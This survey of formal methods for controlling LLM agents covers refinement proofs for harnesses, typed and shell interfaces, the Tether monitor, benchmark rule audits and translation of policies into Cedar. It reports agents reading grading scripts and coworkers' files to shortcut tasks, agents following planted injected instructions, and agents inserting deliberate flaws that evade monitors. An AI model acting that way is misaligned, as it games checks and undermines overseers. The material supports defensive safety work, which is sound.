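The soundness theorem shows that if the abstract model obeys its rule for every possible sequence of actions, and the harness refines the abstract model in this sense, then the harness obeys its own rule at every step, no matter what chooses the actions.

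The proof is by induction on the steps of a run. Take any run of the harness. By R1, it starts in a state that pairs with the abstract model's starting state. Suppose the two are still paired after some number of steps. By R2, the abstract model has a step that matches the harness's next one and leaves the two paired again. Repeating this gives an abstract run with exactly the same actions. The abstract model obeys its rule for every sequence of actions, including this one, so by R3 the result also holds for the harness.

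*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also proposes treating a model's outputs as arbitrary choices among typed actions. It suggests using a program to explore the system's possible states, but warns that long tasks produce too many states. Induction avoids that problem because the proof only has to cover one step from an arbitrary pair of states, however long the run.

### The flown-flight rule by induction

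Suppose the airline's agent has only three tools, `Get-Resv`, `No-Flown` and `Cancel-Resv`. The abstract model keeps only the trace. It may refuse any request, and it cancels a reservation only if the trace already contains a passed `No-Flown` check for that reservation, so it obeys the flown-flight rule by definition.

The real harness keeps the same trace but doesn't search it every time. It keeps a list of cleared reservation numbers, adds a number when `No-Flown` returns "true", and cancels only reservations on the list. A state of the harness pairs with a state of the abstract model if their traces are identical and the trace contains a passed check for every number on the list.

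At the start, the list and both traces are empty, so R1 holds. R3 holds because the two systems have the same trace and produce the same events. That leaves R2, the inductive step. Assume the states are paired and let r be any reservation number:

| The model requests | The harness | Why the states stay paired |
|---|---|---|
| `Get-Resv` for r | looks it up and records the call | The list is unchanged and the trace has only grown |
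| `No-Flown` for r, which returns "true" | records the check and adds r to the list | The trace now has a passed check for r |
| `No-Flown` for r, which returns "false" | records the check | The list is unchanged |
| `Cancel-Resv` for r, which is on the list | cancels r and records the call | The trace already had a passed check for r, so the abstract model can cancel it too |
| `Cancel-Resv` for r, which is not on the list | refuses | The abstract model can refuse too, and nothing changes |

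These five cases cover every conversation a passenger could have with the agent, because none of them depends on what anyone wrote. The proof also catches mistakes in the harness. Suppose a programmer adds r to the list as soon as the agent calls `No-Flown`, before the answer arrives. If the answer is "false", r is on the list without having passed the check, so the states are no longer paired and Dafny rejects the proof.

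Moon and Varshney carried out such a proof for PocketFlow, which arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps in which each step's result determines the next. The verified version has four types of action. Its rule lets the agent read files only inside a given workspace, call only tools on an allowlist, and take at most a fixed number of steps. Language models wrote the specification and the proof, and Dafny checked them and compiled the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney sent the Python program a mix of permitted and forbidden requests, it recorded only permitted events.

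Even these simple rules need care. The published excerpts count a file as "inside the workspace" if its path starts with the workspace's path. If paths are compared as plain text, `/workspace/../secrets` passes this test, even though the two dots lead back out of the workspace. The formula matches the English rule only if other code resolves such paths first.

### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem covers the events in the formal model, so it applies to a working system only if every effect the agent can have is one of those events. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. The airline would break it by giving the agent a second password to the booking database. An email tool could also break it, less obviously. If the agent emails the night desk to ask for RES123 to be cancelled and a member of staff cancels it, the harness records the email but not the cancellation.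 People also have to trust the code that turns the model's text into a typed action, along with the rest of the trusted base.

A narrower interface allows a stronger guarantee. Each new type of action adds cases to the proof, which is tolerable, but a very general action limits what can be proved. Suppose the airline replaces its three tools with one that runs any database command. We can still prove that the harness records every command and runs no more than fifty of them, but a cancellation is now a pattern in the command's text that can be written in endless ways. A general shell command, which can start any program on the computer, has the same effect. Moon and Varshney conclude that, by choosing which actions to offer, the author of a framework largely decides how much anyone can prove about it.

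Even a narrow interface doesn't make it possible to prove that an agent is truthful or doesn't manipulate people. A tool that sends a message to the passenger has a typed argument, but the type is just text. The harness can record the message and limit its length, but no rule about actions and recorded state can establish that the message is honest. Moon and Varshney leave such properties to methods that work on the model itself. An airline could ensure that a few facts, such as the refund amount, match the booking system by having the harness insert them directly, but the model would still write the rest of the message.

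### What a narrow interface costs

People often want an agent because nobody has listed in advance what it will need to do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, identifies the trade-off between flexibility and controllability as the main one in designing action interfaces, and recent measurements suggest that control can bring a large loss of flexibility.

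Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave the same models different interfaces to the same office work, including a catalogue of typed tools and bash, a standard command shell. On TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with 174 tasks, bash raised the average score by 24.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.8 for GPT-5.5. Opus fully solved 51% of the tasks with bash and 24% with the typed tools. On APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law, the gains were 7.4 and 4.8 points. Letting the models write programs that combined the typed tools closed little of the gap. Mak and colleagues recommend bash where a company can isolate the agent, and programs that call a fixed catalogue of tools where security or compliance rules require one.

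During development of the same experiment, agents with shell access found answers in the benchmark's public grading scripts, or read the files behind the simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. Mak and colleagues had to block both routes, neither of which would have been available through a typed tool for asking a coworker a question.

A smaller experiment showed almost no loss in performance. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had agents write short programs in Scala instead of calling tools one at a time. The programs can reach files, networks and other tools only through capabilities, which are values that a program must hold to use a resource and cannot forge. Before a program runs, the compiler rejects it if it misuses a capability. On the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, three models scored 0.8 to 2.6 points higher this way than with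 ordinary tool calls. On a set of programming tasks, the score of the one model tested fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

The two results are compatible. *τ²-Bench* already had typed tools, so the Scala version took nothing away from the agent. TheAgentCompany had no tool catalogue, so Mak and colleagues built one with 60 tools, and tools missing from it may explain part of the gap. For the programming tasks, Odersky and colleagues also offered shell operations, but they warn that the type system doesn't cover outside commands, which leaves a list of permitted commands as the only protection. A narrow interface probably limits an agent only slightly where an organisation has already reduced the work to procedures, as airlines have with cancellations, and considerably where it hasn't.

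The Scala types also fall short of a full specification. The tool `cancelReservation` takes text and returns a reservation, and nothing in that signature concerns flown flights. In principle, `No-Flown` could return a capability that `cancelReservation` requires, so that a program without the check wouldn't compile. Odersky and colleagues used types mainly to protect secrets. Secret files arrive in a wrapper, and a program can transform their contents but not print or send them. Two models were each tested in 131 trials, many of which included planted instructions to leak secrets, and no secret reached the agent's output. Without the wrapper, the weaker model leaked secrets in about 8% of trials.

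### Rules for agents that use a shell

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case of an agent that can run any command. Suppose a company wants to keep a list of its servers private but lets its agent upload status reports to an outside site. The agent uploads a report, copies the server list over the report, and uploads the report again. The monitor should allow the first command and block the third, but it can't tell them apart by their text because they are identical.

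Tether finds out what a command does by running it under controlled conditions:

1. It runs the command in a sandbox, where changes to files go into a temporary layer and a proxy holds outgoing network requests.
2. It records the system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to a network.
3. It translates them into a sequence drawn from 11 abstract actions, such as reading, copying, deleting and uploading.
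4. A monitor written in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, compares the abstract actions with the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. If not, it discards them.

Every file has a label, from public to secret, and a copy takes on the label of its source. In the example, copying marks the report as sensitive, so the policy blocks the second upload, even if the data first passes through several temporary files.

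The 11 abstract actions take the place of the typed interface. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that their policy of 24 rules guarantees seven broader properties for sequences of any length. One property is that an agent that starts without secret data never receives any. As with PocketFlow, the proof doesn't depend on which actions the model chooses.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. Among the runs whose actions Tether can model, it blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. It stopped 50 of those 74 because of edits to protected files that weren't part of the task, and 17 because of reads of sensitive files, often when a command searched the whole disk and opened secret files along the way. Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model,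 caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave Auto Mode their policy, it stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught 89.2% of the attacks.

The comparison somewhat favours Tether because it leaves out runs that Tether can't model. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so false alarms would probably be more common at first in a new workplace. Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance. If one run in a thousand is an attack, the monitor would stop about 47 harmless runs for each attack it blocks.

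The Lean proof doesn't cover the translation from system calls to abstract actions, so people have to trust that translation. Linux offers many ways to move data from one file to another, including ordinary copying, chains of programs and direct transfers inside the operating system. If the translation misses one, a copy of a secret file keeps a public label, and the monitor correctly applies the policy to a false record. As a precaution, the translation assumes that if a program reads one file and then writes another, data passed between them. Tether also blocks some channels that it can't trace, such as shared memory.

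Sistla and colleagues tested the translation by generating sequences of file operations with known labels, running them by randomly chosen methods, and comparing the verdicts with the labels. They also had another agent attack the system. These tests exposed gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name. Over three versions of Tether, the attacking agent's success rate on ten tasks fell from 40% to zero, which is still not a proof. Tether's guarantee holds only if the translation misses nothing, just as PocketFlow's holds only if nothing bypasses the interface.

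Some attacks leave no sign in the system calls. An agent with permission to edit a program can deliberately add a flaw, and the system calls look the same as for an honest edit. By Sistla and colleagues' count, 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required understanding the content, which no formal monitor can do.

### Interfaces designed for checking

Tether has to work out what a command meant from what it did. The Bosque project starts from the other end and designs tools whose descriptions already contain the rules. Bosque is a programming language that leaves out features, such as loops, that make programs hard for automated solvers to analyse. Marron (2026), in *Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling*, builds up the description of a payment tool in stages:

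| Stage | What it adds | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Types | An amount in dollars and two accounts | The agent could send any amount, even a negative one |
| Fixed bounds | The amount must be above zero and at most $100 | Every user has the same limit |
| Context | The user's own limit, a token that authorises payment, and access to the paying account only | The user can't approve a larger payment |
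| Event log | A payment above the limit needs a recorded approval of the same payee and amount | One approval is enough for several payments |

The event log works much like the trace in the flown-flight rule. Only the system that runs the tools can add entries, so an agent can't invent an approval to satisfy the condition. Marron acknowledges in a footnote that approvals stay in the log after they are used, so if the user approves $200 for Tom, the agent could pay him $200 twice. Conditions in Bosque can count entries, so a stricter version could require more approvals than earlier payments of that kind. But someone has to notice the problem first, even when the tool has only three arguments.

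The same conditions can be used to monitor an agent as it runs or to check its plan in advance. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (Marron, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay Tom half of a lunch bill. Its plan asks a language model to work out the amount from Tom's message, then calls the payment tool. The checker treats the model's answer as an unknown number and reports that the payment might exceed the limit without approval. The agent can then add a request for approval before any money moves. By default, the checker considers only text and lists up to a certain size, so finding no violation rules out only small counterexamples, and a complete proof takes more work.

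The Bosque project argues that interfaces that suit solvers also suit language models, because the description includes the conditions, so the model doesn't have to infer them. Its evidence so far is an informal trial in which Gemini 2.5 wrote working code about 20% more often with the Bosque description than with one in TypeScript, a widely used language. If that result holds up, designing for proof would have smaller drawbacks than the bash experiments suggest, at least for tools that someone has described.

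The lunch payment also shows what such a description can miss. If the bill is $45.50, Tom should get $22.75. Suppose the user's limit is $50 and the language model returns the whole bill instead of half. The $45.50 payment satisfies every condition in the table. To rule it out, the description would have to define "half of the bill" for any message Tom might write.

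## How many of the rules given to agents can be made checkable?

Some rules, such as a payment limit, can go into a tool's description, but others, such as "half of the bill", can't. To find out how common each kind is, Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed published benchmarks for agent safety and security. Scoring an agent on safety requires some idea of what it should and shouldn't do. The group first looked at whether benchmark designers write that idea down as rules, and then at how many of the written rules ordinary software could enforce.

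### Most benchmarks state no rules

Hong and colleagues found 80 benchmarks and sorted them by what they tell the agent:

| What the benchmark states | General-purpose agents | Single-domain agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38 | 11 | 49 (61%) |
| Only goals with undefined terms | 14 | 5 | 19 (24%) |
| Verifiable rules that apply across tasks | 0 | 5 | 5 (6%) |
| Verifiable rules for one task each | 1 | 1 | 2 (3%) |
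| Too little information to classify | 2 | 3 | 5 (6%) |
| Total | 55 | 25 | 80 |

In the largest group, designers rely on the agent's common sense. In AgentHarm, for example, the agent should refuse to help forge a passport, but nobody tells it that safety comes before obeying the user. In the next group, designers give the agent instructions, such as to decline any query that "asks private information", but don't define "private".

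Designers don't agree on what such words mean. One benchmark for phone agents requires the agent to ask permission every time it shares private information. Another requires the agent to share confidential information in suitable settings and refuse in others, but gives no instructions on which settings are suitable. In a sales benchmark, one task treats a question about whether a sales lead is qualified as a privacy violation, while another requires an answer to an almost identical question. Hong and colleagues planned to write rules for benchmarks like this one but gave up because the expected answers often conflicted.

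Only seven benchmarks, or 9%, state checkable rules. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a benchmark for in-car voice assistants, marks certain tools as needing confirmation. Before using one, the assistant must list the details of the action and get an explicit "yes". A record of the conversation and the tool calls shows whether it did.

The five benchmarks whose rules apply across tasks all test agents in a single domain. Four are for customer service and the other is *CAR-bench*. Hong and colleagues think only single-domain benchmarks have such rules because an airline agent, for example, has few tools and a known range of tasks, so people can list the rules in advance. A general-purpose agent may be asked to do anything. But 20 of the 25 single-domain benchmarks have no such rules either, although their designers could probably have written some. An operator can't infer from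 a high score on one of those 20 that an agent complies with any particular rule.

### Six ways to enforce a rule

For their second study, Hong and colleagues treated every sentence of the policies in *τ²-Bench* and the in-car benchmark as a candidate rule. To cover a third field, they added MedAgentBench, which tests assistants that work with medical records. It had no safety policy, so they had language models write one. GPT-5.2 produced 50 rules from a description of the assistant and its tools. Another 38 came from an automated hazard analysis, a safety engineering method for identifying how harm could arise and deriving rules to prevent it.

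They set aside sentences that only give information or that an agent's behaviour can't affect. For each of the others, they asked whether any of six mechanisms could enforce it:

| Mechanism | How it works | Example for an airline |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Code checks the facts before it carries out a tool call | Cancel a ticket only if it belongs to the passenger |
| Schema constraint | The harness rejects output in the wrong form | Accept only a message to the passenger or a valid tool call |
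| Temporal logic | The harness checks the order of calls | Block all other tools until the passenger has logged in |
| Information-flow tracking | The harness tracks where data comes from and where it may go | Keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent |
| User confirmation | The harness itself asks the user and waits for an answer | Ask before every cancellation |
| Response template | The harness sends a fixed text instead of the model's own | Show a standard summary after a cancellation |

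The results varied considerably between fields:

| Rules for | Candidates | Within scope | Enforceable | Share of those in scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 120 | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Medical records | 88 | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All | 226 | 126 | 93 | 74% |

Most of the enforceable rules need only simple code. API validation alone is enough for 81% of them in customer service, 65% in the car and 47% in medical records. Only five of the 93, all of them medical, need temporal logic or information-flow tracking, and even those five are simple.

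The number is low partly because a rule about order can often be replaced by a lookup. For example, the cancellation tool can look up the flights itself when the agent calls it, instead of requiring an earlier call to `No-Flown`. The harness then doesn't need to keep a record of earlier calls, and a flight has much less time to take off between the check and the cancellation. Such checks take little effort to write and little compute to run, and agents in Hong and colleagues' later experiment completed at least as many tasks with them as without.

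### Rules that code could not enforce

The other 33 rules comprise nine for customer service, one for the car and 23 for medical records. Hong and colleagues found four recurring kinds:

- **Tone.** A medical assistant may have to remain neutral and avoid offering medical judgments.
- **No fabrication.** An airline agent may not give information that neither the user nor a tool provided.
- **Following a procedure.** An agent that books flights has to get the passenger's details first and the trip details second.
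- **Common sense.** The airline's compensation rule is an example.

All four depend at least partly on what a piece of text means. *Sapien* (2026), a system for enforcing policies on agents, illustrates how a more expressive rule language helps only up to a point. Suppose a user asks an agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". If the policy is only a list of permitted tools, the agent may send any amount to anyone. A policy that uses earlier results can restrict refunds to people who sent money last week and to the amounts they sent. But if two people sent money, either refund would pass. And no exact rule can determine whether an email faithfully summarises a document, so even a detailed policy generally allows some behaviour that the user would reject.

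The limit also appears in rules that look like simple confirmations. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) presents a checker for the in-car benchmark. One rule requires the assistant to close every window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning. If the driver's window is 25% open and the passenger's is fully open, the checker works out that the assistant must close those two and leave the others alone. It can also hold back an action until the assistant has asked the driver and received a "yes".

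However, code can't tell whether the assistant should have asked the driver. If a driver says "open the window", the benchmark's policy requires the assistant to check the driver's preferences and the state of the car first, and to ask only if several valid options remain. Code has no general way to decide which options are valid. In the official test, Bouchekir and colleagues' agent succeeded in all three attempts on seven of ten tasks where a tool or some information was missing, and on four of ten tasks where the request was ambiguous.

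### Rewriting a rule to fit a check

Hong and colleagues point out that people can often replace a rule that code can't enforce with a stronger or weaker one that it can. The booking procedure becomes enforceable if the airline splits the work between two agents and starts the second only when the first has collected the passenger's details. This guarantees the order, but the airline has to redesign its system, and a passenger who opens with "Boston to Denver on Friday" may have to repeat it.

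For compensation, they suggest blocking the relevant tools until the passenger sends exactly the word "compensation". Like a request form, this would fail some passengers who are asking for compensation, such as one who writes "I want my hotel bill paid". The rule also restricts only the tools, so the agent can still offer compensation in the conversation, which the airline wanted to prevent, and could even tell passengers which word to type.

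A banking experiment produced both kinds of error. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) enforced a policy that included a ban on changes the user had not requested. Whether someone requested a payment is a question about meaning, so their check counted a payment as requested if the user had named the recipient or the recipient appeared in earlier transactions. They planted malicious instructions in the data the agent read, and the checks blocked every attempt to pay the attacker. But in 8 of 288 runs, the agent followed a planted instruction by paying someone the user already knew, and the checks allowed it. Another rule, which used the same test for recipients, refused a bill the user had asked the agent to pay, because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

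In both cases, the program applied its rule correctly. The errors occurred because the facts it checked are only a stand-in for "requested" and don't always match it, so better code for the same rule wouldn't remove them.

### Writing procedures as formulas

Hong and colleagues' booking procedure is hard to enforce because its steps are questions in a conversation. If the steps are tool calls, people can write much longer procedures exactly. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, do this with a version of linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every point from here on" and F means "now or at some later point", so the rule that every search must eventually be followed by a citation is:

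G(search → F cite)

The language also has ready-made conditions on calls. `Before(a, b)` is true if the agent's first call to tool a comes before its first call to tool b. Suppose an airline wants its agent to look up a passenger before booking a flight. `Before(Lookup, Book)` seems right, but by definition it is false if the agent never calls one of the tools. If the passenger decides not to book, the agent has broken the rule. The airline needs a longer formula, where ∨ means "or":

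¬`Called(Book)` ∨ `Before(Lookup, Book)`

Under this rule, the agent either books nothing or looks up the passenger first. It is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it during the run. Elkoussy and Perez check such rules before each call and leave liveness properties until the run ends.

The tasks used to measure compliance were generated from twelve patterns, such as loops and branches. Each task requires between 2 and 50 calls to tools that do simple arithmetic and have uninformative names such as `tool_a`. A program works out the correct sequence of calls and derives a set of rules from it. An agent's score is the share of rules it satisfies, with more weight on rules about order and the number of calls.

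Without enforcement, the average scores of seven models ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. Every model did worst on the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer on 94% of tasks but passed only 15% of the checks on overall order. Scoring only the answers would have missed these failures. In a hospital, a skipped check can matter even when the recommendation is right.

Blocking each violation with a warning improved the scores of five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87. Two models that already scored well did slightly worse. This setting doesn't guarantee compliance, because the agent can override a block by immediately repeating the same call. A stricter setting ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. Three models got their lowest scores under it, since a model can't recover from a mistake once its run is over.

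The same score can serve as a reward in training. After Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on simpler tasks, its average compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. Compliance also improved on patterns absent from the training tasks, but the trained model still committed some violations.

They also tried to formalise a rule against fabrication. It requires every file path, identifier and number in an answer to appear in the output of some tool. Three models answered questions about where functions and classes are defined in public code, with tools for listing and reading files. Code can check this rule exactly, yet it doesn't capture much of what people mean by fabrication:

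- An answer that names nothing satisfies the rule trivially. Logicians call this vacuous truth. When the instructions told the models to answer from evidence or refuse, more answers passed, but most of the additional ones were refusals.
- An answer can name a real file that has nothing to do with the question. Code accepted 20.9% of all answers, while a language model that read the full traces judged only 6.4% to be supported.
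- At most about 4% of any model's answers were both correct and supported under the rule. The two larger models often answered correctly from memory without looking anything up.

So procedures made of tool calls can be enforced, and so can part of "no fabrication". But the evidence comes from artificial tools, and the program that generated the tasks also supplied the rules. Elkoussy and Perez note that in a real organisation, experts would have to write the rules. They also warn that blocking an agent halfway through a transaction can leave records in an inconsistent state.

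### How far the figures reach

Hong and colleagues' 74% describes the three sets of rules they studied, not agent rules in general. The customer-service and in-car rules come from two of the few benchmarks that state precise rules. Language models instructed to write verifiable rules produced the medical set, which may also have raised the share that could be made checkable, although the medical set's share was still the lowest of the three. Without that set, which makes up 57 of the 126 rules, the overall share would be 86%.

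The group also decided for themselves which rules were enforceable, discussing borderline cases until they agreed. They consider 74% a conservative lower bound, because mechanisms they didn't think of might enforce more rules. But they wrote working checks for only 23 of the 34 medical rules they classed as enforceable. The benchmark's software already enforced one, and the other ten required medical knowledge that the group lacked, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. If we count only rules with working checks, the medical share falls to 42% and the total to 66%.

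Kirmayr and colleagues, who created the in-car benchmark, were less optimistic about its rules. They check 12 of their 19 policies with code and leave seven to a language model, because they consider code infeasible for those. Hong and colleagues classed 17 of 18 in-car rules as enforceable. The two counts use different units, but the gap probably also arises because Kirmayr and colleagues have to judge what an assistant did, whereas Hong and colleagues can let the harness do part of the assistant's job. For example, if a driver wants a window more than 25% open while the air conditioning is on, the assistant must warn about wasted energy and ask for confirmation. Recognising a warning in the assistant's own words takes judgment, which is unnecessary if the harness shows a fixed warning and waits for a "yes".

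Even a working check is weaker than a proof, and Hong and colleagues tested theirs only on benchmark data. Their ticket-ownership check shows what could go wrong. The original cancellation tool takes only a ticket number, so they added the user's ID as a second argument, and the code compares it with the ID of the ticket's owner. But the agent supplies the user's ID. If it copied the owner's ID from the booking record, the check would pass for anybody's ticket, unless the harness also made sure the ID belonged to the logged-in user. Someone trying to prove the rule would discover that this safeguard was missing, because the proof would fail without it. They would also need a formal specification, and specifications like those for *Soteria* take hours to write.

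Deployed agents have different rules from the ones in benchmarks. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, collected the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. Language models split the files into 2,116 statements and classified them, and people reviewed a sample of 100. Of these statements, 1,361 were rules:

| What someone needs in order to check the rule | Share | Example |
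|---|---|---|
| Judgment about reasoning, communication or style | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes" |
| The contents of files | 38% | "Prefer const over let" |
| One command, file access or network connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly" |
| The order of events or the flow of data | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing" |

People evidently write specific rules for agents with broad powers, though benchmark designers rarely do. Excluding the 17% that depend on judgment, about one rule in five concerns order or data flow, compared with 5 of 93 in Hong and colleagues' study. The share is higher partly because a coding agent with a shell has no single tool, like the airline's cancellation tool, where a programmer can put a lookup. A project could still avoid some ordering rules, for instance by having the commit command run the tests.

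Not all of the other 83% are ready to enforce, because Zheng and colleagues asked only whether a rule concerns something that shows up in files or system activity. One of them tells the agent to update the documentation when behaviour changes, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a change.

Most of these rules also leave out something a program would need. Only 26% of the 1,127 rules in this group name all the relevant commands, files and patterns. For 64%, someone has to look at the project, for example to find out which command runs "the full test suite". Another 9% depend on the current task, such as whether the user has approved an update. Overall, a programmer could turn only about 22% of the 1,361 rules into checks from their text alone. Zheng and colleagues propose that the agent fill in the details, because it has already read the project and the request. Rules from the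 user or the platform load before the agent starts, so the agent can add restrictions but can't weaken those rules.

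## Can language models translate written rules into correct formal ones?

Having an agent fill in a rule's missing details is a small case of autoformalisation, in which a language model translates ordinary language into a formal one. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each set of rules for *Soteria*, mostly reading the policy and checking output that a program had generated. They later audited their results and still found rules they had encoded wrongly and others that were missing.

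### From a policy document to Cedar rules

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to automate most of this work. Their rules are in Cedar, a language that Amazon Web Services created for stating who may do what in a piece of software. A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a principal (here, the agent) on a resource, and it can include conditions. The flown-flight rule might look like this:

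```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"Cancel-Resv", resource)
unless { context.noFlownPassed };
```

The word `context` refers to facts the harness supplies with each request. Cedar evaluates one request at a time and keeps no record of earlier ones, so other code has to search the trace and report whether the check passed. By default, Cedar denies any request that no rule permits. A rule that forbids a request overrides every rule that permits it, as Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove It, Part 2*, an Amazon guide for start-ups.

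Mondl and colleagues' pipeline has four steps:

1. A program converts the descriptions of the agent's tools into a schema, which lists the possible actions and the types of their arguments.
2. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy, and drafts Cedar rules.
3. A deterministic checker rejects drafts that have syntax errors, use names missing from the schema, contradict themselves or constrain nothing. The model sees the errors and can try again up to three times.
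4. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules mean the same as the original text.

Only the third step gives a definite answer, but it tests little of the rule's meaning. If the model wrote `when` instead of `unless` in the rule above, the rule would forbid cancellation exactly when the check had passed. The syntax would still be correct and the rule would still constrain something, so only the second model could catch the mistake.

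Mondl and colleagues applied the pipeline to the 88 medical-records rules that Hong and colleagues had classified by hand. They also had Claude Opus 4.7 convert further restrictions from the code of Hong and colleagues' tools. Comments in the published rules show how much interpretation the translation required:

- The policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The Cedar rule forbids queries for more than 50 results, a number that isn't in the policy.
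- If a new entry duplicates an earlier one, the policy tells the agent to confirm that the user wants it. The Cedar rule forbids duplicates altogether.
- Before the agent prescribes a drug, the user must confirm an allergy review. The Cedar rule reads a yes-or-no fact, which other code sets to "yes" if a user's message matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked" or "none".
- An earlier rule blocked urgent orders even when the user had asked for one, which contradicted the policy. Mondl and colleagues replaced it.

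The rules also begin by permitting everything, which reverses Cedar's default of denying requests. So if the model fails to translate a prohibition, the agent can do what the policy forbids.

### What a high block rate means

To evaluate the rules, Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from Hong and colleagues' experiments and counted how many the rules would have blocked. Among runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record, the rules blocked nearly all:

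| Recorded runs | Runs with an attempted write | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, unrestricted web requests | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary tasks, typed tools | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary tasks, typed tools with Hong and colleagues' checks | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial tasks, all three set-ups | 99 | 99 |

Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rates to broader coverage, since Hong and colleagues had written checks for only 23 of the 88 rules. That may be partly right, but a rule that banned all writing would score even higher. Among runs in which the agent tried to write something, the Cedar rules blocked 98% of the ordinary ones and 100% of the adversarial ones, so they barely distinguished between ordinary and adversarial runs. The totals also imply that the rules blocked 94 of the 216 ordinary runs with typed tools in which the agent never tried to write anything.

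One of the two rules that fired most often, 416 times, forbids any write unless the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed. An unconfirmed write breaches the policy even if it is what the doctor asked for. In a live conversation, a blocked agent could ask for confirmation and the doctor could give it. A recording can't show whether that would happen, and Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete. Readers therefore can't tell from the figures whether the rules provide good coverage or block too much.

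### How often translations are right

A better test compares each translation with a correct formal version. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a language for describing tasks to planning software kept their meaning. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, tested translation into Cedar on 200 cases for which they had a correct policy. Cedar suits this test because a solver can determine whether two policies permit exactly the same requests and, if they don't, find one they treat differently. When a model wrote the policy directly from the requirements, its policy was equivalent to the correct one in 66% of cases. The same model reached 89% with a more careful method.

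In that method, the model first splits the requirements into small conditions, each linked to its source sentence. A person, or a model standing in for one, approves them one by one. A program then calculates which requests the policy must permit and which it must refuse. The model writes the policy, and a solver checks it against those limits and returns a counterexample if the policy violates them. On 221 tasks where the limits were supplied, the method always produced a policy that satisfied them. This suggests that the remaining errors come mostly from interpreting the requirements rather than from writing Cedar.

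Such errors can start in the schema. In Vatsa and colleagues' example, a musician wants band members to be able to download tracks from a new album. If the schema records only that a user is a "band member", and not which band they belong to, a member of any band can download the album. Later checks can't reveal the omission because they all use the same schema. An airline would have the same problem if its schema recorded only whether a passenger had insurance, when its policy depends on whether the insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

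In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) set a task with harder logic. They asked models to write specifications for 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, instead of programs that solve them. Each specification had to define which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. In one simple example, the problem is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A specification that accepts any position where the number occurs is too weak, while one that rejects lists with repeated numbers is too strict. The tests included inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's programs.

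Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models have since replaced all three. Three open models scored below 26%, often because they made syntax errors in Verus, the verification language for Rust that the task required. Many of the other failures occurred on problems the model could solve. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct program for 153 of the 187 problems it had specified wrongly.

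Many specifications were too weak. When Agarwal and colleagues counted only the tests that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 76.6% of problems. Including the tests it should reject lowered this to 57.8%. A rule for an agent that is too weak lets forbidden actions through. When the same model judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 incorrect ones. The final step of Mondl and colleagues' pipeline also relies on a model as judge, so it probably misses errors too, although its judge is a different model.

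These success rates don't carry over directly to an airline's policy, because customer-service rules usually have simpler logic than competition problems but much less precise wording.

Even the reference specifications used to grade models in existing benchmarks contain mistakes. In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared model-written specifications with these references. Their screening flagged 61 of the 762 references as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of those probably defective.

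### Rules that constrain nothing

An airline has no correct formal version of its policy to compare with the model's, because that is what it wants the model to write. A solver can still easily detect some mistakes, such as a rule that constrains nothing. Amazon's service for controlling agents runs similar checks before it deploys Cedar policies, and reports any that permit everything, refuse everything or have no effect.

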